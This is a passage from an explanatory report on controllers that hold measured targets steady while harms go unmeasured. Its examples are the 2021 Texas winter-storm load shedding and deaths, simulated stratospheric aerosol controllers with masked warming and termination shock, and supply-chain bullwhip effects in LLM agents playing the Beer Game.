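The panel recommended automatic shunt reactors, voltage control by renewable plants, and real-time information about reactive power and small generators. People are more likely to object to measurements of how households are faring than to a voltmeter at a solar farm. Electricity readings every few minutes can show when people get up, go out and go to bed, and in 2009 the Dutch senate blocked a plan for compulsory smart meters, largely because of privacy concerns.

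A common compromise is to report only the total for a street. But like the total for East and West, a street total can stay the same when one household goes without and its neighbours use more. This conflict between privacy and monitoring is hard to solve through engineering, because a statistic protects a household's privacy to the extent that nobody can work out the household's state from it.

Designers can still choose to collect less revealing data. To share out power cuts fairly, a controller needs to know whether each home has power and how long the power has been off, which reveals much less than a record of consumption. Many smart meters can already send a short signal when the supply fails, but they can't report that someone in the house relies on an oxygen machine. Britain keeps a register of customers who may need extra help in a power cut, but people have to sign up, so it misses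 those who have never heard of it or don't want a company to know about their health.

### Estimating what nobody measures

State estimation gets more information from existing sensors. A computer runs a model alongside the real system, predicts each reading, and corrects the model in proportion to the prediction error. In the two-district example, the prediction and the reading are both 20, so the correction is always zero. If the model starts with no gap, it will still show none when the real gap has reached 6.2.

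When the readings contain some information about the hidden variable, estimation can work well, but it needs accurate supporting data. Albustami and Taha tested this with a program that checks whether a disturbance could set off further disconnections. With a voltage sensor on the plant's side of each transformer, the program certified 110 of 185 simulated disturbances as safe. When it instead calculated that voltage from the transformer's exact setting and grid-side measurements, including the plant's power, it certified 61. Without the power measurements, it certified none. In three of the four test grids, an error of about 0.6% in the transformer setting was enough to remove every certificate based on calculated voltages.

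The program labels a plant "insufficient data" when the possible error is larger than the safety margin, instead of treating the plant as fine. An estimate of which homes are cold could usefully carry the same label.

### Asking people

A survey can pick up harms that no sensor measures, including ones the designers never thought of. Its main weakness is speed, and the faster a hidden problem grows, the more often the survey has to be repeated. Suppose a survey measures the gap between East and West to within 0.5. If the utility then cancels the measured gap, up to 0.5 remains. That remainder may grow to 3.1 if the next survey comes ten steps later, but only to about 1.0 if it comes after four.

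Surveys also tend to miss small groups. A random sample of 400 people will include about eight from a group that makes up 2% of the population, too few to show much about how that group is doing. During a power cut, an online survey will miss many of the people who have lost power. And if the answers determine who gets electricity, people have a reason to exaggerate their need.

### Rules that need no measurement

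Another approach is to change the system so that the hidden variable corrects itself, as happened when the simulated solar plants responded to their own local voltage. For fairness, a similar fix is a rule that moves each power cut to the next neighbourhood after an hour. This keeps the gap in hours without power from growing and requires no data about households. However, the rule treats every home alike, even though an hour without power may be a nuisance in one home and an emergency in another.

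## Who was harmed when the Texas grid was kept stable in 2021?

In February 2021, Texas utilities meant to rotate power cuts from one neighbourhood to the next, but some people went without power for as long as four days in freezing weather. Human operators and automatic relays controlled the grid without AI, but they were regulating its frequency, as an AI system in their place would have done. They brought the frequency back to its target during a storm that killed at least 246 people.

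The fullest account is *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the final report of an inquiry led by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid in most of the state. That grid is not synchronized with neighbouring grids, and in 2021 it could import at most 1,220 megawatts.

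### Four minutes and 23 seconds

On the evening of Sunday 14 February, as people heated their homes, demand reached a winter record of 69,871 megawatts. Generators began failing at about 10 p.m., and the grid lost roughly 6,000 megawatts in three hours, mostly because equipment froze. Faulty readings caused many of the failures during the storm. Power stations measure pressure and water level through thin pipes filled with water, and when the water freezes, the reading is wrong. One coal unit shut down while producing 577 megawatts because a frozen sensor showed too much water in its steam drum.

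ERCOT first called on customers who had agreed to cut their use in an emergency. At 1:20 a.m. it started ordering load shedding.

| Time on 15 February | Load shedding in force or ordered (MW) | Frequency (Hz) |
|---|---|---|
| 1:20 a.m. | 1,000 | 59.944 |
| 1:45 a.m. | 2,000 | 59.820 |
| 1:50 a.m. | 5,000 | 59.496 |
| 1:55 a.m. | 8,500 | 59.306 |
| 2:02 a.m. | 10,500 | just above 60 |
| 2:30 a.m. | 9,000 | 60.062 |

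The first cut brought the frequency back to 60 hertz by 1:26 a.m. Then more than 3,200 megawatts of generation failed between 1:35 and 1:49, and the frequency fell below 59.4 hertz, the level at which relays at many power stations start a nine-minute timer. It stayed below that level for four minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed there for the full nine minutes, the relays would have disconnected about 17,000 megawatts of generation, which could have blacked out the entire grid.

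By 2:30 a.m. the system counted as stable, with 9,000 megawatts of customer demand still disconnected. The shortage then grew, and load shedding peaked at 20,000 megawatts that evening. ERCOT did not order the last of it restored until 11:55 p.m. on 17 February. For more than two days, unavailable generation averaged 34,000 megawatts, nearly half the record demand. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some of them because ice had brought down local lines. Authorities told over 14 million people to boil their water because pipes had burst and pumps had stopped.

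### Why the cuts did not rotate

ERCOT orders local utilities to cut a set number of megawatts, and the utilities choose which circuits to switch off. They avoid circuits that serve hospitals, police stations and other critical customers. They also have to keep at least 25% of the load connected for automatic load shedding, because a relay can shed only a circuit that is still on.

This leaves much less demand to rotate outages across. As a rough example, suppose demand is 70,000 megawatts, of which the relays need 17,500 and critical circuits take another 17,500 (the last figure is a guess). That leaves 35,000 megawatts to rotate. If the operator has to shed 5,000, each remaining circuit is off for one hour in seven, rising to four hours in seven, or nearly 14 hours a day, if it has to shed 20,000. Even perfect rotation would have been harsh, but nobody would have been without power for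 four days straight.

FERC and NERC found that utilities struggled to rotate the power cuts and switched off some of the circuits reserved for relays to disconnect automatically if the grid's frequency fell. This gave the utilities more circuits to rotate but weakened the protection against another fall. Keeping those circuits on would have made the grid safer but lengthened the cuts for customers on other circuits.

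### How power cuts reduced the supply of fuel

Many Texas power stations burn natural gas, and much of the equipment that extracts and processes the gas runs on electricity. When a utility cut off a gas facility, less gas reached the power stations. Some of them then produced less electricity, which made the shortage worse and required more load shedding.

How much this matters depends on how much gas-fired generation is lost when the operator sheds load, which nobody knows. If every 1,000 megawatts of load shedding shut down 100 megawatts of gas-fired generation, the operator would have to shed another 100 to make up for it, which would shut down another 10, and so on, until the total load shed reached about 1,111 megawatts. If every 1,000 megawatts shut down 500 instead, the total would be 2,000.

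Utilities had plans to protect critical customers, but most of the gas production and processing facilities that the inquiry surveyed were not on their lists. Gas companies applied for critical status through the Railroad Commission, the state's oil and gas regulator. Its form stated that it did not apply to "field services", which may have discouraged producers from applying. ERCOT did not foresee the problem because it does not choose which circuits to disconnect.

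FERC and NERC could only partly measure the loop. Across Texas and nearby states, freezing and bad weather caused 58% of the fall in gas production. Loss of electricity caused 23.5%, or 21.5% in another passage of the same report. Fallen lines cut power to some gas facilities while load shedding cut power to others, and the inquiry could not separate the two.

The timing suggests that load shedding worsened the gas shortage but did not start it. Of the gas-fired generators that had trouble with their fuel supply, 60% had already failed or cut output by the end of 14 February, before any load shedding. Loss of electricity already accounted for 18.1% of the fall in gas production during the gas industry's 24-hour day ending at 9 a.m. on 15 February, though load shedding had been under way for less than eight of those hours. On 17 February, the worst day, the share was only slightly higher,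 at 21.6%, but the total loss was larger, with Texas producing 70% less gas than its January average.

### Counting the dead

The state health department's final count was 246 deaths in 77 counties. It compiled the figure from death certificates, special reporting forms and informal reports that it verified, according to Svitek (2022) in the Texas Tribune. The department classified 148 of the deaths as direct, 92 as indirect and six as possible.

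Insurance Journal (2022) lists the causes of death. Hypothermia killed 161 people, 125 of them aged 60 or older. Another 25 died when an existing illness got worse, for example because dialysis or oxygen treatment stopped. Road accidents killed 22, carbon monoxide 19, fires 10, and falls and other injuries 9. FERC and NERC connect most of these deaths to the power outages, though icy roads would have killed people anyway. Some people died from carbon monoxide or fire because they were trying to keep warm. A mother and her seven-year-old daughter died after a car was left running in a garage.

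This kind of count includes a death only if somebody links it to the storm. If an old man with heart disease dies in a freezing house, his death certificate may list only the heart disease. BuzzFeed News (2021) therefore estimated excess deaths, the number above what would normally be expected. Its reporters fitted a model with a long-term trend and a seasonal curve to weekly deaths from 2015 to 2019, then used it to predict deaths in each week of 2021. They subtracted the predicted deaths and the deaths from COVID-19 from the recorded total. In the week ending 20 February, Texas had about 702 excess deaths (range 426 to 978). Deaths from cardiovascular disease jumped in the same week.

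The best estimate is nearly three times the final official count, and the bottom of the range is 1.7 times that count. However, the method showed no clear signal for Hurricane Harvey, which killed just over 100 people in Texas in 2017, so it can miss a disaster of that size. It also cannot separate the effects of cold from those of power cuts. The best evidence on that point comes from the BuzzFeed article, as quoted by HPPR, a public radio station. Neighbouring states that had the storm without the mass outages showed no spike in deaths. Those states have far fewer people than Texas, which makes a spike harder to detect, but the comparison suggests that the loss of power killed many people who would have survived the cold.

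Evidence from nursing homes supports the same conclusion. Of 1,174 homes in Texas, 231 reported losing power or water. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* compares changes in mortality at those homes with changes at the rest. It associates the loss of power or water with a death rate 0.13 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval, 0.03 to 0.23).

### Who lost power

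Outage records usually cover whole counties, which in Texas can have millions of residents. Shah and colleagues (2023), in *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm*, got a finer picture from satellite images of lights at night. Each pixel covers a square about 450 metres across. They compared its brightness on the nights of 15 to 18 February with its usual brightness over the previous 13 months:

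z = (brightness in the storm − usual brightness) ÷ usual variation

They removed cloudy and moonlit images and corrected for snow, which reflects light. If a pixel's z was below −1.6, they counted everyone in it as having lost power. They chose this threshold because it best matched the county records. They then combined the pixels into census areas that typically have fewer than 2,000 residents.

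The map agreed fairly well with other data. In Austin, its estimates for individual postcodes correlated strongly with the utility's own figures (r = 0.94). Around Houston, 89% of the places it marked as dark had an outage, according to voltage sensors, but it missed about a quarter of the places that lost power. It was unreliable in thinly populated counties.

On average, 18% to 19% of people in predominantly white areas lost power, compared with 33% in the areas with the largest share of minority residents. Shah and colleagues used regressions to control for other differences and found that minority areas were 1.5 to 3 times as likely to lose power.

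The average in Texas was between 22% and 24% at every level of income, but richer areas fared worse once the regressions took race into account. In one regression, the odds of an outage rose by 7.8% for each extra $10,000 of median household income. This is surprising because several earlier studies of other outages had found that poorer people were more likely to lose power. Race made little difference in poor areas but a large difference in rich ones. The predicted chance of an outage was 30% to 35% in the wealthiest white areas and 70% to 80% in wealthy areas with mostly minority residents.

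The method could explain some of the income result. If wealthier families left for hotels or relatives' houses, their streets would have gone dark even with the power on, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that such movements could cause errors. They found that their errors were unrelated to race or income, but they checked this only at the county level. A University of Houston survey that they cite gives some support to the racial gap. In it, 72% of Black and Latino respondents and 66% of white respondents had lost power, a much smaller gap than in the satellite data.

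The study makes no claim about what caused the racial gap in outages. Satellite images don't show whether a utility switched off a circuit or ice brought it down. Hospitals and other critical facilities reduced an area's chance of an outage by only about 16%, too little to account for the gap. Part of the gap reflects geography, because outages were concentrated in southern and eastern counties where more minority residents live. Old wiring may also have contributed. The same pattern could have occurred even if utilities chose which circuits to switch off without considering who lived there.

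Outages are also a poor measure of who was harmed most. The satellite passed only once a night, so it could not show how long each outage lasted, nor could it show who was old, ill or without another source of heat. The official causes of death suggest that age and illness mattered a great deal.

### Would a collapse have been worse?

ERCOT officials said at the time that a total blackout could have lasted for weeks or months, which is hard to verify. Spain and Portugal restored power within 16 hours in 2025, but they had mild weather, working power stations and help from their neighbours. Texas had frozen power stations, little gas and weak connections to grids that were also short of power. FERC and NERC recommended further study of whether the generators that restart a grid after a total blackout would be reliable.

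Cutting off some customers to save the rest was still the right decision, however long the blackout after a collapse would have lasted. A collapse would have cut power to everyone, including the hospitals. Restarting the grid would not have thawed the gas wells, so the operators would still have been short 34,000 megawatts and would have had to shed load anyway.

The grid's frequency determined how much load the operators had to shed and how fast, but not which customers would lose power. In the first 40 minutes, the operators had no time to consider who those should be. But the load shedding went on for another 70 hours, and utilities could have set many of the priorities before the storm.

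The shortage could also have been smaller. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid to the north, shed at most 2,718 megawatts, for a little over four hours in total, largely because it could import power from the east. Stronger connections would have helped Texas, but some of the extra power would have come from imports its neighbours also needed. Better preparation for cold would have helped without reducing their supply. After a similar storm in 2011, federal investigators recommended protecting power stations against freezing, yet 26 generating units in ERCOT still had no winter plan in 2021.

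### What Texas has changed

In June 2021 Texas passed Senate Bill 3, which requires generators, and the gas facilities that supply them, to prepare for extreme weather and be inspected. State officials must map the electricity supply chain every year, and regulators must decide which gas facilities count as critical. Only those ready to operate in a weather emergency can qualify. The Railroad Commission had already rewritten its form to include gas production. In October 2021 the state utility commission ordered generators to take specific precautions by December, such as installing windbreaks and enclosing vulnerable sensors.

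ERCOT did not order load shedding during cold spells in December 2022 and January 2024, though neither was as long or severe as the 2021 storm.

The law also requires utilities to hold load-shedding drills every summer and winter, and the utility commission must examine whether they followed their plans. Utilities must also tell customers how to apply for critical-care status, but anyone who does not apply is still left out. None of the provisions that FERC and NERC describe limits how long a household can be without power.

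## Can a climate controller hit its temperature targets and still harm people?

Stratospheric aerosol injection is a proposal to cool the Earth by releasing sulphur dioxide more than 20 kilometres up, where it forms tiny droplets that reflect some sunlight back to space. Large volcanic eruptions have cooled the planet in the same way. No one has tried it on a scale that would affect the climate, so all the results below come from computer models. There, controllers have held the global temperature close to its target for up to 150 years, but rainfall, sea ice and an ocean current still changed. The models don't include people, so any harm to people has to be inferred from changes in the climate.

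Most of these controllers are not AI. They apply the proportional-integral rule from the thermostat example, usually once a year.

### Why use feedback on a climate

Nobody knows exactly how much the planet will warm or how much a tonne of aerosol will cool it, so a controller that follows a schedule set in advance could miss its temperature target. MacMartin, Kravitz and colleagues argue in *Dynamics of the coupled human-climate system* (2014) that feedback can compensate for this uncertainty, as it does in aircraft and heart pacemakers.

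Feedback also has a drawback called the waterbed effect. A controller that suppresses slow changes in temperature always amplifies some faster ones. If a few naturally warm years lead it to inject more aerosol, the extra cooling may arrive during a naturally cool spell and deepen it, because the climate takes time to respond. Averaging several years of data or waiting for governments to agree lengthens the delay and worsens the problem. A controller that responds gently avoids large swings but takes longer to correct real errors.

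### Three targets and four injection sites

The standard design comes from Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues, in *First Simulations of Designing Stratospheric Sulfate Aerosol Geoengineering* (2017). Its controlled variables are three averages over the Earth's surface. If T is the mean temperature at latitude ψ, they are

T₀ = average of T
T₁ = average of T × sin ψ
T₂ = average of T × (3 sin²ψ − 1)/2

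T₀ is the global mean temperature. T₁ rises when the northern hemisphere warms more than the southern, and T₂ rises when the poles warm more than the tropics. Greenhouse gases raise all three. T₁ is partly a proxy for where tropical rain falls, which is affected by the temperature difference between the hemispheres, and T₂ is partly a proxy for sea ice, which melts as the poles warm.

The controller can release sulphur dioxide at four latitudes: 30° and 15° north, and 15° and 30° south. It first decides how thick the aerosol layer should be. The measure is optical depth, which is higher when less direct sunlight gets through. For the global average, the rule is

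optical depth = 0.011 × (years since 2020) + 0.028 × e + 0.028 × Σe

where e is how many degrees too warm the past year was, and Σe is the sum of these errors so far. The first term is an advance estimate. Without injections, the simulated world warms by 0.0595 °C a year, and one unit of optical depth cools it by about 5.26 °C, so the layer has to thicken by 0.0595 ÷ 5.26 = 0.011 a year. The other two terms correct this estimate.

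Suppose that after ten years the past year was 0.2 °C too warm and the yearly errors add up to 0.5 °C. The controller's output is then 0.11 + 0.0056 + 0.014, or about 0.13. Each unit of output means releasing 30 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide at each of the two 15° sites, so each site releases 3.9 million tonnes that year. Similar rules for T₁ and T₂ then move some of this north, south or towards the poles. If the poles are too warm and the controller sets a polar component of 0.05, releases at the 15° sites drop to 2.4 million tonnes each and the 30° sites release 2 million tonnes each.

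Aircraft can't remove aerosol once they have added it, so the controller can't always meet all three targets. It prioritizes the global mean, then the hemispheres, then the poles. When researchers repeated the design in 20 simulations, the controller met the first two targets but offset only about 80% of the change in the third.

### What the 2017 controller left uncontrolled

Kravitz and colleagues tested the controller on a high-emissions scenario from 2020 to 2099. The global mean temperature's root-mean-square deviation from its 2020 level was 0.19 °C, while the same model without sulphur dioxide injections warmed by more than 4 °C. In 2099, the controller injected 51 million tonnes.

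In their summary, Kravitz and colleagues describe the side effects as "potential objectives for which we did not control". The high latitudes were too cold in summer and too warm in winter, because aerosols cool only when there is sunlight to reflect, whereas greenhouse gases warm all year and most strongly in winter. An annual average does not show these errors because they cancel. Arctic sea ice in September grew beyond its 2020 extent. Global rainfall fell below its 2020 level but stayed above its pre-industrial level.

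This was a single simulation in one model, and none of the regional changes in temperature or rainfall over its last 20 years was statistically significant, so it is weak evidence of harm to any particular region. The untreated world in the same scenario was also far hotter. But some kinds of regional harm would not show up in the three averages. If western Europe cooled by 2 °C while an equal area of the Pacific at the same latitudes warmed by 2 °C, T₀, T₁ and T₂ would all stay the same, just as the gap between East and West did not show up in their total supply.

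### Holding rainfall instead of temperature

Lee, MacMartin and colleagues (2020), in *Expanding the design space of stratospheric aerosol geoengineering*, made rainfall and sea ice the controlled variables. They ran two simulations from 2060 to 2095, using the same four sites and a similar rule. The first controlled global mean temperature, the position of the tropical rain belt and the September extent of Arctic sea ice. The second replaced temperature with global mean rainfall.

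The table shows what percentage of the change caused by warming each controller undid, averaged over 2075 to 2095. A value of 100% means the controller undid all of the change, and anything higher is an overcorrection.

| | Temperature, rain belt and sea ice controlled | Rainfall, rain belt and sea ice controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Global mean temperature | 97% | 71% |
| Global mean rainfall | 148% | within 1% of target |
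| Tropical rain belt | 99% | within 5% of target |
| Arctic sea ice in September | 108% | 81% |
| Difference between equator and poles | 68% | 65% |

Controlling the rain belt directly worked much better than using a proxy. The 20 earlier simulations had relied on the temperature difference between the hemispheres, and they overcorrected the rain belt's position by about 50%.

However, no amount of aerosol could restore both temperature and rainfall. In the model, restoring the global temperature takes an optical depth of about 0.15 per degree of warming, but restoring global rainfall takes only 0.10. Dimming sunlight reduces rainfall more than an equal amount of greenhouse warming increases it. The controller that held rainfall steady therefore left about 1.2 °C of the 4.05 °C of warming (29%) in place.

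The regional effects were also mixed. The original three-temperature design reduced rainfall over northern India and the Amazon. Both new controllers increased it over India but reduced it further over the Amazon. Each new controller was simulated only once, so the results are too uncertain to guide farming decisions, but they illustrate how changing the target can help one region at another's expense.

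Lee and colleagues chose not to give the strategies an overall score, because that would require subjective judgements about how much each goal matters. That is reasonable for a scientific paper, but anyone running such a system would have to make those judgements.

### The same targets, a different Atlantic

Controllers with the same targets can produce different climates. Lee, Tilmes and Bednarz (2026), in *Exploring divergent long-term stratospheric aerosol injection scenarios*, ran two controllers for 150 simulated years while carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year. Both used the same four sites and the same targets for T₀, T₁ and T₂. One had an advance estimate for each target, while the other had one only for T₀ and relied on feedback for T₁ and T₂.

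Both met their targets, but the first ended up injecting mostly at 15° south, and the second mostly at 30° north and south. The Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north from the tropics, stayed strong under the second. Under the first it kept weakening, though more slowly than with no injections. The North Atlantic was also colder under the first than under the second, and tropical land and south-western Europe were drier.

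Each outcome probably sustained itself. When the circulation weakens, less heat reaches the northern hemisphere, so T₁ falls. The controller responds by moving aerosol south, where it does less to support the circulation. When the circulation is strong, it carries more heat north, so the controller moves aerosol north, which helps keep the circulation strong. Someone looking only at the three temperature averages could not have told the two outcomes apart, although the injection locations would have strongly suggested which one was occurring.

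Each of these controllers was also simulated only once, in one climate model, and a different model might respond differently. Lee and colleagues then changed the starting assumptions in an earlier, more realistic 35-year experiment and again found a second way to meet the same targets. Surface temperatures differed significantly in some regions, but the Atlantic circulation changed only slightly.

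An engineer's choice of a starting estimate, which would ordinarily seem like a technical detail, changed the climate of Europe over 150 years. Lee and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the priority of each target, the strategy for reaching it and the reasons for their choices.

### A more detailed target

Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*, compared a crude temperature target with a detailed one. They warmed the oceans in a differentiable climate model by 4 °C, then used an optimiser to cool five bands of ocean and bring land temperatures back to normal. A differentiable model lets a computer calculate how a small change in each control would affect the error, without running a separate simulation for each. The optimiser chose new settings every eight simulated days.

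One version penalised only the error in the average land temperature. The other minimised, apart from small penalties on the controls,

(average error)² + 0.5 × (variance of the error from place to place)

If half the land were 2 °C too warm and the other half 2 °C too cold, the error would be zero in the first version and 0.5 × 4 = 2 in the second.

The cruder version did slightly better on average land temperature, removing 93.2% of the warming, compared with 92.3% for the version that matched the whole pattern. But it concentrated its cooling at the equator, which replaced excess tropical rain with a shortage of about the same size. The pattern-matching version spread its cooling more evenly, and its error in equatorial rainfall was almost ten times smaller, although neither version's objective included rainfall. It also cut the mean-square error in land temperatures by a factor of 27,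 compared with 12 for the cruder version, using about 10% more cooling effort.

Dubey and colleagues contrast this with the three-number aerosol target, which did not restore rainfall unless researchers controlled rainfall directly. Their more detailed target probably explains part of the difference, since errors in different places can cancel in an average. But their experiment was also easier. It warmed the ocean and then let the controller cool it, so reversing the temperature change nearly reversed its cause. Aerosols leave greenhouse gases in place and offset the warming by dimming the sun, which reduces rainfall even when the temperature is right, so the result may not carry over to real aerosols.

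A detailed target also needs enough controls to meet it. With three ocean bands instead of five, the optimiser still removed about three quarters of the average land warming but did not improve rainfall. Designers should therefore check a proxy against variables that the controller is not trying to improve, as Dubey and colleagues recommend. They should run this check using the controls that the real system would have.

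### Masked warming

Greenhouse gases can keep accumulating while a controller holds the temperature steady. In the 2017 simulation, each million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year cooled the planet by about 0.097 °C, so the 51 million tonnes a year used by the end masked about 4.9 °C of warming. In the 2026 experiment, the masked warming reached 5.1 °C.

The temperature record would not show this, but the injection rate would. People who used the temperature record to estimate the burden would also underestimate its growth if they assumed that each degree of cooling always takes the same amount of injected material. In the 2026 experiment, a degree of cooling took 9.5 million tonnes a year during the first 50 years and 13.4 million during the last 50. Reflecting sunlight also does not stop carbon dioxide from making the oceans more acidic, as Cavraro (2024) points out in *Advocating Feedback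 Control for Human-Earth System Applications*.

If the injections stopped, most of the aerosol would fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, and the masked warming would begin to appear. Researchers call this termination shock. If, as a rough illustration, half of the 4.9 °C returned in ten years, the world would warm by about 0.25 °C a year, four times as fast as the untreated world in the same scenario. Farmers, cities and ecosystems would have far less time to adapt than if the warming had never been masked.

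A war, an economic collapse or a political dispute could cause such a stop. An interruption would do less harm if someone restarted the injections quickly, and a planned phase-out could spread the warming over decades. Both options require institutions that last as long as the masked warming does. A reward based only on keeping the temperature on target does not penalize a controller for increasing the world's dependence on it.

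### Learned climate controllers

AI has so far played a small part in this research, but several papers propose a larger one. *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (2019) suggests that reinforcement learning could help to decide where and when to release aerosols. Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold (2019), in *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem*, describe how this might work. Each year, their proposed agent would choose one of ten amounts of aerosol for each of 73 bands of latitude. It would train on a fast neural-network imitation of a climate model, with the reward

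−max [a × |change in rainfall| + b × |change in temperature|]

The changes are measured from the pre-industrial average, a and b are weights, and the maximum is over every place on Earth. The reward therefore depends only on the place whose climate has changed the most.

Scoring each region separately prevents a good result in one region from cancelling a bad one in another, as can happen with global averages. But it gives an uninhabited stretch of ocean the same weight as a densely populated river delta. Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold suggest weighting regions by population and by how well they can cope, which would bring the reward closer to measuring welfare.

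The training episodes last only ten years, so an agent could build up a large amount of masked warming without ever encountering the consequences of stopping. Designers could address this by penalizing masked warming or including sudden interruptions in the training.

In *Solar geoengineering strategies based on Reinforcement Learning*, Quan, Koll and colleagues (2025) have since trained an agent in an idealised climate model. It learned stable and plausible strategies within several dozen simulations, and the best strategy depended on when the injections began. An agent trained for one starting date might therefore do badly if governments took ten years longer to agree.

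Cavraro proposes dividing the work between two control loops. The slower one would choose setpoints over months or years, and its requirements could include a minimum level of global welfare. The faster one, which might use reinforcement learning, would implement those setpoints. People would still have to agree on how to measure welfare and where to set the minimum.

### Who could choose the temperature?

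Researchers must pick a setpoint to run a simulation. Kravitz and colleagues used the climate of 2020, the 2020 study used the average for 2010 to 2030, and Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold proposed the pre-industrial climate. These research baselines carry no political authority. Kravitz and colleagues write that they "are not qualified to undertake" the task of choosing the most important objectives, and MacMartin and colleagues explicitly leave aside how governments might agree on a target.

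Real choices about the climate would help some people and harm others. A cold country might want a warmer setpoint than a low-lying island state, and two countries that agreed on the temperature might still disagree about rainfall. *Who decides?* (2026), published by ARIA, the British research agency that is spending £56.8 million on climate-cooling research, reports that there is still no agreement on who would decide whether to use cooling methods, who would control them or on what terms. In two studies that ARIA funded, strategic competition and state sovereignty tended to drive negotiations more than concern for the climate did, and participants often overlooked scientific experts.

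Sources disagree somewhat about whether one actor could seize control. Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold thought that a wealthy country such as China, Russia or the United States could probably start injections alone, and might disrupt the Indian monsoon by doing so. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. Both could be right, since a great power has far more money and aircraft than a rogue actor. Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026) warns that governments and companies increasingly appear to be seeking a strategic advantage from these technologies while regulation lags behind.

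Small groups may also influence the decision before most governments have a position. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a private meeting of researchers, advocates and funders. Such meetings can be useful, but people whose rainfall might change had no obvious way to take part in this one.

Some opponents reject the idea that anyone should choose a setpoint. The campaign for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement opposes treating planetary "techno-fixes" as an option for climate policy. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) reports that researchers concluded precaution in international law also weighs against using solar geoengineering. This position avoids both termination shock and the dispute over the setpoint. Its main weakness is that a ban on aerosols would do nothing by itself about emissions, which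 are already changing the climate without the consent of the people most exposed to the change.

Masked warming complicates consent once injections have begun. A country that objected to the setpoint after 50 years could not safely demand an immediate shutdown, because the shutdown might harm it more than the setpoint did. Before the first large injection, governments would therefore need to agree on how to change the setpoint and how slowly to phase out the injections.

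## What do automated supply chains hold steady?

The controlled variable in an automated supply chain is the inventory position, which is the stock on the shelf plus orders on the way, minus anything customers are still waiting for. The company that owns the stock usually chooses the setpoint, which engineers call the order-up-to level. The main disturbance is demand. Each day or week, the controller orders enough to bring the inventory position back up to the setpoint. This rule is much older than AI, but some learned controllers still use it.

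### How a small rise in demand grows

Suppose a shop sells 100 units a week and deliveries take two weeks. It orders weekly, so its order-up-to level must cover three weeks of expected sales, or 300 units. It expects next week's sales to equal this week's. A wholesaler supplies the shop, a distributor supplies the wholesaler, and both order the same way. Then the shop's weekly sales rise to 110 and stay there.

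| Week | Customers buy | Shop orders | Wholesaler orders | Distributor orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 140 | 260 | 740 |
| 2 | 110 | 110 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 0 |

In week 1 the shop orders 110 units to replace what it sold, plus 30 to raise its inventory position from 300 to 330. The wholesaler can't tell that the 30 is a one-off, so it treats 140 as the new weekly demand, raises its own inventory position to 420 and orders 260. The distributor then orders 740, and nothing for the next four weeks. When fluctuations grow along the chain like this, it is called the bullwhip effect.

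The shop's rule works out to

order = demand + 3 × (change in demand since last week)

The second term responds to how fast demand is changing, so it amplifies short-lived fluctuations. Its size depends on the delay, so the 3 would be a 5 if deliveries took four weeks.

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, give a formula for the amplification at one link, assuming that demand varies independently from week to week and that orders can be negative:

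variance of orders ÷ variance of demand = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² ÷ (2 − λ)

Here θ is the number of weeks the order-up-to level covers, and λ is the weight that the forecast gives to the latest week. For the shop, θ is 3 and λ is 1, so orders have 25 times the variance of demand. A steadier forecast with λ = 0.2 reduces this ratio to 2.6. The ratio falls to 1 only if the forecast gives new sales no weight. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the field, reports more generally that order-up-to rules with two common forecasting methods amplify every pattern of demand, whatever the delay.

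A controller can also correct only part of the gap each week. According to *Deepbullwhip* (2026), smoothing orders this way reduces peak amplification, but stock takes longer to recover. This trade-off may be worthwhile for beer but not for antimalarials at the start of an outbreak.

### AI agents in the Beer Game

The Beer Game is a classroom simulation from the 1960s in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide once a week how many cases to order. Only the retailer sees what customers buy. Long and colleagues replaced all four players with AI agents and instructed each one to minimise costs, which were $0.50 a week for every case in stock and $1 a week for every case it owed. In the standard test, customers buy four cases a week at first and then eight.

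The benchmark was 11 teams of students at Georgia Tech, whose costs over 20 weeks averaged $3,207. Agents running GPT-4o mini, an older model, cost $7,093. GPT-5 mini cost $2,142, a third less than the students, and a small Qwen model cost $728. With a spending limit and shared data on customer demand, the Qwen agents got this down to $652, about 80% less than the students. (The text and the results table name different versions of Qwen.)

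However, a few teams with very high costs raised the human average. The median team spent $1,735, and seven of the 11 did better than GPT-5 mini. The best team spent $695.50, slightly less than the Qwen agents without help. The AI agents' advantage was therefore mostly in avoiding very high costs, though they didn't always avoid them.

Long and colleagues ran a 25-week version of the game 30 times with each model, with the same customer demand each time. GPT-5 mini's costs averaged $3,927 but reached $8,644 in the worst run. Qwen's averaged $1,585 and reached $2,847. The retailer's orders varied little from run to run, but the distributor's and factory's varied widely, and the differences grew over the weeks. Long and colleagues call this agent bullwhip. It appeared even when customers bought exactly four cases every week, so the agents' own inconsistency was enough to cause it.

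The same feedback that amplifies changes in demand also amplifies inconsistent decisions. In the researchers' simplified model, if all four agents are equally erratic and each link multiplies variance by 2.6, the factory's orders vary between runs at least 28 times as much as the retailer's. Taking a majority vote among 10 or 100 answers for each decision did not solve the problem, probably because the agents kept making the same mistakes, such as failing to count stock already on its way.

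Two other measures worked better. A cap on total spending cut Qwen's average cost by 22% and its highest cost by 45%. Further training, which pooled experience from all four positions into one shared model, cut the average to $952 and the highest to $1,353. Training a separate model for each position on its own costs made the chain do worse than no training.

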